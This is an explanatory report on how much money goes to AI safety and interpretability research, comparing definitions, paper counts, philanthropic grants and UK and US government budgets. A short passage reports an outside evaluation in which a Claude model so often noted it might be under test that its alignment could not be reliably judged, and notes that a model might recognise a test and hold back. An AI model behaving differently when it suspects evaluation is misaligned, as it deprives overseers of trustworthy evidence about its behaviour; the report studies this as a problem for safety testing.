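# Spending on AI safety research and on understanding how AI systems decide: its scale, its adequacy and its effect on policy

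## What counts as AI safety research, and what would underinvestment mean?

AI safety research is research meant to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Companies, universities, government institutes and charities carry it out, and much of it now concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. People usually contrast it with capability research, the research and training meant to make AI systems able to do more. Many researchers, economists and officials think that safety gets too little money compared with capability, and that governments cannot regulate AI systems well if nobody understands them. Whether they are right depends on both budgets and definitions, and people who quote spending figures often omit the definitions.

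### Why a trained model is opaque

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. A bank's lending program could have a line that refuses any applicant whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income, and anyone who wondered why it had turned down a customer could find that line.

Modern AI models have no such line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes deep learning, the method used to build them. A model consists of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training the model works through an enormous number of examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its performance. In an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though no engineer programmed in either. After training,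 the model's behaviour depends on billions of these weights.

The makers of an AI model can read every number inside it, but they lack a way to translate those numbers into reasons. This opacity is different from commercial secrecy, which also exists and keeps outsiders from seeing the numbers at all. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He concedes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chose one word over another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

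Some AI systems are more opaque than others. A credit scorecard that adds up ten weighted factors may also have learned its weights from data, but a clerk can still work through it by hand. Neural networks are harder to follow because of their size and because each layer builds on patterns that the previous layer picked out.

### The main kinds of safety research

Discussions of AI safety research often refer to five kinds of work. Alignment research aims to make a system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Robustness research aims to keep a system working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately hostile. Behavioural evaluations judge a model only by its outputs. Monitoring means watching a system in use so that someone can step in when it misbehaves. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model when it produces an output.

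*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the field differently, by when the work happens: assessing risk, developing the system, controlling it after release, and preparing society for failures that still occur. The last became a separate heading only in 2026, because incidents had increased despite efforts at prevention. A budget that includes work on social preparedness will be larger than one that covers only work on the model.

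### Explaining a result and knowing the process

Suppose a bank uses a trained model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects one. The applicant wants an explanation of the decision, meaning an account, given to a person or a regulator, of why the system produced that particular result. The bank might answer that the applicant's debts were too high, and that the loan would have been approved with 5,000 dollars less debt. It can often find this out without examining the model's internals, by rerunning the application with different figures until the result changes. Amodei gives mortgage assessment as a case where the law requires explainable decisions and opacity therefore keeps some AI models from being used.

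The bank's answer can be true without revealing how the model reached its decision. The model may have already lowered the applicant's score because of a pattern of postcode and shopping habits that tracks ethnicity, with the debt only making the final difference. Finding that out would require knowledge of the internal process: what the model extracted from the application and how it combined the pieces. That knowledge would help an auditor a great deal, but in raw form it would be almost useless to the applicant, who wants to know what to change or contest.

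Before releasing a general-purpose model, a lab may test it for dangerous abilities. Suppose the testers ask for help in making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, and the model gives none that works. The testers need to know why it failed, but the transcript could look the same whether the model lacks the knowledge, has the knowledge and a safeguard that a determined user could remove, or recognised the test and held back.

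That last possibility is already a practical problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an example in the Singapore agenda, in which Apollo Research, an outside testing group, evaluated a Claude 4.6 model from Anthropic. The model's output mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Behavioural tests are still informative when a model produces a working attack, because that proves it can. A clean result is much weaker evidence, and knowledge of the internal process would add most in that case.

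So money spent on explaining loan refusals may do little to help safety testers, and vice versa. A claim that "we do not understand how AI decides" could refer to either problem.

### The narrow and the broad definition

In the narrow sense, AI safety research studies the risks of advanced AI, such as systems that help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and the loss of human control. The broader sense also includes work on problems such as bias, privacy and reliability.

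Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for the broad sense in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of the literature. They searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and screened nearly 2,800 candidates down to 383. These papers addressed eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data that causes a classifier to make mistakes. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction and the few papers about existential risk. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and mostly left out preprints and online forums, where a good deal of work on advanced AI first appears, so the review probably understates the amount of safety research in the narrow sense. It still shows that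 many researchers work on making AI safe without any reference to catastrophe.

The choice of definition affects how much AI safety research people count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University deliberately defines it broadly, as research focused on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. This includes work on explainability, bias and robustness but not most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, since even broad definitions differ in what they exclude. Using this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that about 45,000 safety articles were published between 2018 and 2023.

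Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used the narrow definition found in frontier labs' own safety policies. A language model classified papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract, and counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had earlier classified papers from twelve conferences, many of them the same, using a looser definition of safety and a separate category for ethics. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both, so including ethics more than doubles the total. Silva then matched the two datasets and found that only 27.3 per cent of 1,882 papers labelled as safety in the earlier study met the narrow definition. Most of the rest were classified as reliability or general machine learning.

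A fourth count, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), covers only papers on generative AI with authors at major AI companies or research universities. It includes technical and policy work on safety and reliability throughout a product's life.

| Count | What it includes | Where it looks | Safety papers | Share of all papers there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Risks from advanced AI | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
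| Roytburg and Miller | Safety alone | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety, ethics and mixed | Same | 6,442 | 6.3% |
| ETO | Very broad | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Safety and reliability | Generative AI, major companies and universities, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

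The broadest definition in the table, ETO's, gives the lowest share because ETO divides by all AI research in English, including a great deal of applied work that would not appear at leading conferences. The year matters too, since the narrow share in Silva's data rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 6.4 per cent in 2025. Comparing ETO's 2 per cent with that 6.4 per cent could wrongly suggest that safety research makes up a larger share when defined more strictly.

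Only part of the narrow class is about catastrophe. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how to make it misbehave) and alignment training make up 72 per cent of it. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal mainly with scheming and deception, biological risk, controlling untrusted systems or testing for dangerous abilities. Silva also separates the two senses of understanding a decision, counting interpretability as safety (761 papers) and explanations for affected people as ethics (31). The gap between those two numbers is partly an artefact of the classification, because Silva put other work on explanation in a separate class with reliability.

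The definition of AI safety research is disputed. Silva uses the narrow definition to criticize it, arguing that it decides whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias, and that none of the 2,182 papers names Black communities in its abstract. The practical argument for a narrow definition is that a funder learns little about either spam filters or bioweapons from a total that combines them. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier. Because definitions vary and change, a spending total is of little use unless its definition is stated.

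### Dollars, people, papers and compute

Analysts measure research effort in dollars, people, papers or compute (the computing power used to train, study or run models), and the results can differ greatly for the same organisation.

Safety's share of a lab's research depends on how it is measured. A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them working on safety, and each costs 500,000 dollars a year. The lab also spends 2 billion dollars a year on compute, of which 20 million goes to the safety teams. It publishes 60 papers a year, 40 of them about safety, because it keeps most of its capability results private. Safety then accounts for 5 per cent of the researchers, 1 per cent of the compute, 1.8 per cent of the total spending and 67 per cent of the papers.

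Measuring safety research in dollars allows all of it to be added together, but companies rarely publish the breakdown, and somebody has to decide what counts as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include work on training language models to follow instructions using human feedback among their safety papers. The same technique made chatbots into products that customers pay for, so an accountant could record its cost as either safety research or product development. A dollar also buys different amounts of research in different places, since one salary at a frontier lab might support several university researchers.

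Outsiders can estimate the number of people working on AI safety from staff pages and job titles. This method misses engineers who spend a day a week on safety, and it counts a student with little computing power the same as a senior scientist with a lot. Papers are public and easy to count, so the best-documented totals use them. But counting papers treats minor and major results alike and misses work that companies don't publish. Silva's corpus also leaves out preprints, workshops and industry reports, even though many tests for dangerous abilities appear in company reports.

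Access to compute determines who can run experiments on the largest models, but it is a poor measure of research that needs little compute. Amodei points out that academics can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources, so a small share of compute may support a fair amount of research. A single training run can also serve both safety and capability, which makes it hard to decide how much of its compute to count as safety research.

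### What underinvestment means

Underinvestment means that one more dollar of spending would bring society more than a dollar of benefit. The definition concerns the next dollar because safety research could have had high average returns and still have reached the point where more money would bring little benefit. Benefits to society include those to people who didn't pay for the research, which economists call spillovers.

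Suppose, for illustration, that spending S million dollars a year on safety research brings society a benefit of 20√S million dollars. The square root represents diminishing returns, because the most useful projects are funded first. An extra dollar of spending then brings 10/√S dollars of benefit, which is two dollars when spending is $25 million, one dollar at $100 million and fifty cents at $400 million. The right amount in this example is $100 million, and anything less is underinvestment.

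Suppose two countries both face this curve. The first spends $10 billion on capability research and $100 million on safety, a ratio of 100 to 1. The second spends $100 million on capability research and $25 million on safety, a ratio of 4 to 1. The first is spending the right amount on safety, while the second is passing up safety research that would repay its cost twice over. Capability spending does not appear in the formula, so a low ratio of safety to capability spending cannot by itself prove underinvestment.

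Ratios do carry information if more capability means more harm to prevent. Suppose that the first country doubles its capability spending, and that this doubles the benefit of safety research at every level, to 40√S. The next dollar then brings 20/√S, and the right amount rises from 100 million to 400 million. If the country kept its safety spending unchanged, it would be underinvesting, and its falling ratio would be evidence of that. But this reasoning assumes that harm grows with capability and that research can reduce it, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

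In practice, arguments in this debate tend to merge these steps. In the Singapore agenda, Bengio and colleagues observe that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and conclude that research needs more public and private money. The observation alone does not support that conclusion. They also hold that present science does not adequately cover some severe risks, which is better evidence because it suggests that useful work remains undone. Yet they add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For such harms, more money might do more good if spent on enforcement than on research.

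## How much do foundations and private donors give?

Foundations publish many of their grants, so their giving is easier to count than government or company spending. Most of the totals use the narrow definition of AI safety, but they also include a good deal of non-research spending, such as training programmes and computer security. Some funders' totals also cover other dangers, such as nuclear war.

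### From $9 million to $1 billion

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. By 2023 Open Philanthropy alone was giving about $46 million a year. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

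Giving has grown much faster since then. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post, that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will commit over $1 billion in 2026 if it stays on track. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, gives a higher figure for 2025 of over $400 million, which Coefficient shared privately. Policy grants may account for the difference, since Coefficient's list doesn't mention them, but neither source explains it.

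In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, Alexander Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because helping to found new organisations takes so much staff time. Six months later, that giving was on course to nearly triple. The September post gives two main reasons: staff had come to expect very powerful AI sooner, and they wanted the field to be ready for a wave of new donors.

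Only part of this money pays for research. Berger's letter puts Coefficient's technical safety grants at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Technical research was about 27 per cent of the AI total in 2024 and 45 per cent in 2025. The letter's dollar figures replace the $40 million and "over $130M" in Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau*, an event notice that appeared before the end of 2025. Quoting $400 million as Coefficient's research spending for 2025 overstates it by a factor of about two and a half.

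Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants totaled $46 million in 2023. Its technical grants alone came to $46 million in 2024, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that giving had stood still. Part of the jump from $46 million to $168 million could be a change of definition, because the 2023 figure comes from the public grants database and may leave out some of what Coefficient now counts.

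Field-building mostly means training people and starting organisations. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. A grant like that may lead to a lot of research eventually, but it produces little in the year it is made.

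The totals also record commitments, which can take years to spend. Coefficient's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Coefficient has also encouraged grantees to pay higher salaries and buy more compute. So if its giving triples, the amount of research will probably less than triple, at least at first.

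### The collapse of FTX

The field has already had one funding boom. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, started a charitable arm called the Future Fund. By August it had promised roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, including $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. For comparison, Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in all of 2023.

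FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the donations they received after 11 August. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

The damage went beyond the lost grants, because Bankman-Fried had been the best-known backer of effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good. Many AI safety donors came from that movement, which Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes as having been nearly discredited. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That lesson has been hard to apply in AI safety because one funder still provides most of the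 money.

### The main funders

The table gives each funder's AI safety grants in millions of dollars. "Reported" figures are amounts the funder has published for money already committed or directed. "Planned" figures are targets the funder has announced. "Estimated" figures are outsiders' calculations from public information, and some are little better than guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Notes |
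|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 (reported) | over 1,000 (planned) | Technical research, security and field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | over 50 (reported) | 350 (estimated) | Advises wealthy donors; the 2025 figure includes nuclear risk |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 (estimated) | 250 (estimated) | Includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 (estimated) | 100 (planned) | Misuse, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare |
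| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 (estimated) | 20–40 (planned) | Main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 (reported) | 20 (estimated) | Academic research |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 (estimated) | no figure | Urgent gaps; pools several donors |
| Manifund | 6 (estimated) | 6 (estimated) | Open platform for small, fast grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 (estimated) | no figure | Individuals and new projects |
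| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 (estimated) | New in 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 (planned) | Training charity that began making grants in 2026 |

Two of the larger entries for 2026 are weak, including the one for Longview. Longview's website showed $89 million in total grants at the end of 2025 and $266 million the following June, and the 2026 estimate doubles the difference. The 2025 figure comes from Longview itself, whose account of that year mentions a $10 million nuclear consortium among more than 50 projects.

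The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is even harder to classify. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The programme has four parts: protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for organisations that can't afford much of it, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Only the third is clearly AI safety research. When OpenAI set out the foundation's plans in March, it listed independent testing, industry standards and foundational research under that heading. Pandemic defence may well reduce the harm AI could do, but most of it would be useful even if AI had never existed.

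The same money can also appear in such a table twice. Suppose a large foundation gives away $100 million, including $4 million to a smaller fund. The smaller fund adds $2 million from individual donors and passes all $6 million on to researchers. The two funders' totals add up to $106 million, though donors have given only $102 million. An analyst can avoid this by counting either only what the original donors give or only what the final recipients receive.

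AI safety funders often give money to or through one another, so some of it can be counted twice. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, Coefficient has funded BlueDot, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Public money can overlap with private money too. A $20 million US National Science Foundation programme for 2023 and 2024 included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. These sums are small compared with the total, however. The 2025 column adds up to about $495 million, and the total would still be $476 million if every dollar from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund had come from other funders in the table.

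Coefficient accounts for 71 per cent of the $495 million. Removing the possible double counting and using the higher figure of $400 million for Coefficient's giving raises its share to 76 per cent. The entries for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, using the middle of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's range. Coefficient's share falls to 56 per cent, but the fall depends heavily on the two weak estimates. If only a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million went to model safety, Coefficient's share would be 63 per cent.

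Coefficient itself depends on a few people. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and only a little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. 80,000 Hours notes that Good Ventures has stopped funding some of Coefficient's areas of work in the past. One advantage of concentrated funding is speed. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for it. But if Coefficient rejects a project, perhaps wrongly, the other funders are much smaller. The next largest gave about a seventh as much in 2025.

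These figures exclude gifts that individuals make directly to charities, which can be very large. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, received a single gift of cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than the total of the 2025 column.

By mid-2026, 80,000 Hours estimates, philanthropic funding for AI safety over all years came to less than $5 billion.

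### Forecasts of giving from AI wealth

Much larger numbers have circulated since May 2026, when *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimated that AI wealth would add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable giving. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calls the calculation "napkin math". The OpenAI Foundation owned 26 per cent of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders held roughly 13 per cent of a company worth $900 billion and had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, or about $90 billion. Ransohoff allowed another $60 billion for Anthropic's employees, whose donations the company matches. These amounts total $370 billion, and if the donors spend a tenth of it each year, they will give $37 billion. If both companies double in value and the donors spend 15 per cent a year, they will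 give about $110 billion, which Ransohoff rounds down to $100 billion.

In September, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported Berger's figure of roughly $40 billion a year. Berger was describing what would happen if donors spent as fast as Ransohoff had assumed, so the figure is not an independent estimate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) likewise treats it as a projection that depends on the two companies' stock market listings.

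Both figures cover all causes, including global health, medical research and animal welfare. Nobody knows whether AI safety's share would be closer to a tenth or a hundredth. A tenth of $37 billion would be $3.7 billion a year, about twice the total for 2026 in the table, and a hundredth would be $370 million, much less than Coefficient already plans to give.

Donors may also spend less than the assumed 10 per cent a year. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July discussion with Berger, the political theorist Rob Reich says that giving has tended to stay at 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, even among the wealthy. At 1.5 per cent, $370 billion would yield about $5.6 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because Reich's rate seems to be a share of people's wealth and Ransohoff's is a share of money already meant for charity. Reich's stronger objection is that many of the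 donors will use donor-advised funds, which give them their tax deduction at once and let them choose the charities later, with no deadline. Berger replies that such funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich accepts that average but says some people empty their accounts within a few years and others leave the money there for a lifetime.

Reich also explains how the forecast could be too low. Donors who think AI will transform the world within ten years have good reason to spend now, because they expect the dangers soon and because a richer world may need less charity.

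### What has happened since Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, well above the $900 billion in Ransohoff's sum. Canelakes (2026), in *Voluntary, revocable*, describes three separate pools of charitable money:

- The company has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. It has not said when the fund will start paying out.
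- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares by one estimate, which would bring matching gifts of about $53 billion from the company. Many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.
- The co-founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing calls the founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to hold their shares for up to a year.

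The values move with the share price. The technology site TechCrunch put the first two pools together at about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95. By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64 and the same shares were worth about $144 billion. The $12 billion lost in those few days is more than twice the total that philanthropists have given to AI safety.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 and grants of about $41 million that year. Those grants were about 0.02 per cent of its assets. The foundation's giving has since sped up. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax filing, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants for all causes over the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred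 million. The $1 billion is 0.6 per cent of $167 billion.

Adding that $167 billion to Anthropic's three pools gives roughly $420 billion, or $42 billion a year at Ransohoff's rate of 10 per cent. On paper, the forecast has held up, but very little of the Anthropic money has reached charities. The company has announced gifts separate from these pools, mainly to causes other than AI safety: $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI.

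The expected windfall has already affected AI safety budgets. Coefficient Giving says organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. It has increased its grants partly so that these organisations will be large enough to use the new money when it comes. If share prices fell sharply before then, some of them would have expanded in expectation of donations that never came.

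## How much do governments spend?

Governments pay for AI safety mainly through state institutes, which test advanced models and fund some outside research. The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £60 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $11 million. Philanthropic funders' figures for 2026 total roughly twenty times those two budgets combined.

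### The British and American budgets

The British institute tests the most powerful models before release and does its own research. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until a new government broke up that department in summer 2026. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models.

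CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research for the 2026 financial year and "up to" $10 million to CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11 million.

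| Programme | Amount | Period | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £66m | 2025/26 | Testing, research, running costs | Allocated |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Same | Planned |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £120m extra | Not stated | Testing, research, technical standards | Announced October 2026 |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | over £27m | From February 2026 | Research grants, partly with private money | Announced; first grants awarded |
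| Challenge Fund (UK) | £5m | From March 2025 | Research grants | Announced |
| CAISI (US) | $11m | Financial year 2026 | Testing, standards, promotion of US AI | Appropriated |
| CAISI (US) | $28m | Financial year 2027 | Same | Requested |
| All NIST work on AI, including CAISI | $56m | Financial year 2026 | Measurement research, standards, testing | Appropriated |

Every row shows a budget, a plan or a promise, so actual spending may differ. DSIT (2025) warned that the figures in its four-year plan for the institute were a guide and that it might move money away from programmes that underspend.

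Official sources differ on how much NIST's 2027 request includes for CAISI. Gates and Szakal, who are NIST officials, give $28 million, while the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives $27 million. The committee adds only the $16.05 million meant for expansion to the existing $11 million. NIST seems to also include $0.95 million of routine adjustments.

Counting all of CAISI's budget as safety spending is generous. NIST (2026) lists five areas of work for CAISI. Two are the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The other three are spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China.

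### Why a four-year total is misleading

The British government's 2025 Spending Review gave the AI Security Institute £240 million over four years, or £60 million a year, which is 9 per cent less than the £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

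The same mistake distorts comparisons between countries. The UK's £240 million works out at $80 million a year, about 7 times CAISI's annual budget of $11 million. Comparing the UK's multi-year total, about $322 million, with CAISI's annual budget raises the ratio to 29 to 1. These figures use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million.

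The £120 million increase announced in October 2026 is harder to convert to an annual figure, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the money without a time period. If the institute gets it over three years, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it gets it all in one year, its budget will triple and then fall back.

### Research grants, running costs and testing

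The institute spends most of its money internally. If each of its 100 technical staff costs £200,000 a year, including pensions and office space, they would account for £20 million, and the other £40 million would have to cover managers, policy staff, compute, contractors and grants. The published plan doesn't give this breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total goes to research.

Testing alone can cost a lot. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because a model's measured abilities depend on how much compute the testers let it use. A model that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed in a day, and a tester who can afford only the hour will report that the network is safe. So a flat budget could mean weaker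 tests even if the number of tests stays the same.

Grants to outside researchers are much smaller. The UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025 for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems. The Alignment Project, which the institute leads, is larger. It has over £27 million and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Dividing the whole sum among those projects would give each about £450,000, but a second round was due that summer.

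Not all of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, a Canadian research institute and the Australian government. Two other backers, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also appear among the philanthropic funders, so adding the public and private totals would count some of their money twice. The press release doesn't include Britain's share.

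Britain also funds research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs risky projects with large potential benefits. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with £59 million over several years, funds research into ways to give mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. ARIA's whole budget, most of which is unrelated to AI safety, was £184 million in 2025/26 and should reach £400 million by 2029/30.

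In the United States, university researchers depend more on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of academic computer science. The NSF's safety programme for 2023 and 2024 had $15 million of public money, plus a contribution from Open Philanthropy.

### Other governments

Figures for other countries are less complete. In 2024, Canada promised its safety institute C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. Singapore's institute grew out of a university centre that received S$50 million from the state in 2022, but that money was for trustworthy digital technology in general.

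Only part of the budget of the European Union's AI Office could count as safety spending, because the office also encourages European companies to develop and use AI. Much of that part pays for enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose models rather than for research. A world total would have to include the office's safety spending, the European research programmes, and state-backed work in Japan, South Korea and China, so the British and American figures together are a minimum.

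### Promoting AI and making it safe

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that British ministers set aside £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for building up and using AI, and that £240 million of this went to the institute. Safety therefore received 12 per cent of the money. The remaining £1.76 billion was for promoting AI, including a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research and up to £500 million for a unit that invests in British AI companies.

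The plan may not include all promotional spending. Greenberg reports that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, will put £1.6 billion directly into AI between 2026 and 2030. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a minister told the House of Lords about a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. Adding both would raise the ratio to about 19 to 1. That is probably too high, because UK Research and Innovation spends some of its money on DSIT's behalf, so some money may be counted twice. Some of the promotional spending also helps safety researchers, who need computers too.

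The two kinds of spending are easy to confuse in the October 2026 Budget package. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms". The Treasury lists £415 million of this under AI security. The institute gets £120 million, £165 million is for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million is for cyber defences that use AI. The biosecurity and cyber projects could prevent a great deal of harm, including harm from AI, but they mostly apply AI to security problems and don't study whether AI systems themselves are safe. Quoting £700 million as Britain's new money for AI safety research would overstate it about sixfold.

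A similar ratio isn't possible for CAISI because the same money is meant to serve both purposes. Gates and Szakal describe the requested $17 million increase first as a way to speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, and then as funding to test models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. The House Science Committee divides the expansion into $11 million for evaluating American and foreign systems and $5 million for publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

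Public budgets have shrunk quickly relative to philanthropic funding. The British institute's budget of £66 million (about $89 million) for 2025/26 was 18 per cent of the roughly $495 million that philanthropic funders gave or committed in 2025. In 2026 its budget of £60 million (about $80 million) is less than 5 per cent of their $1.8 billion, and CAISI's budget is 0.6 per cent of that total. Coefficient Giving's commitments in August 2026 alone exceeded the British institute's original four-year budget.

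The philanthropic total for 2026 includes rough estimates, multi-year grants and a lot of spending that isn't research, so the true gap between philanthropic and government spending is smaller than the totals suggest. But the British institute's budget, all of NIST's work on AI and the whole of the Alignment Project add up to only about $173 million, even if all the money is counted as public and as one year's spending. That is just under a tenth of the philanthropic total.

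### Increases, cuts and new names

Britain and the United States both took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names in 2025. Britain did so in February, and its explanation narrowed the institute's subject. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, said in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, came closer to rejecting the original purpose, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

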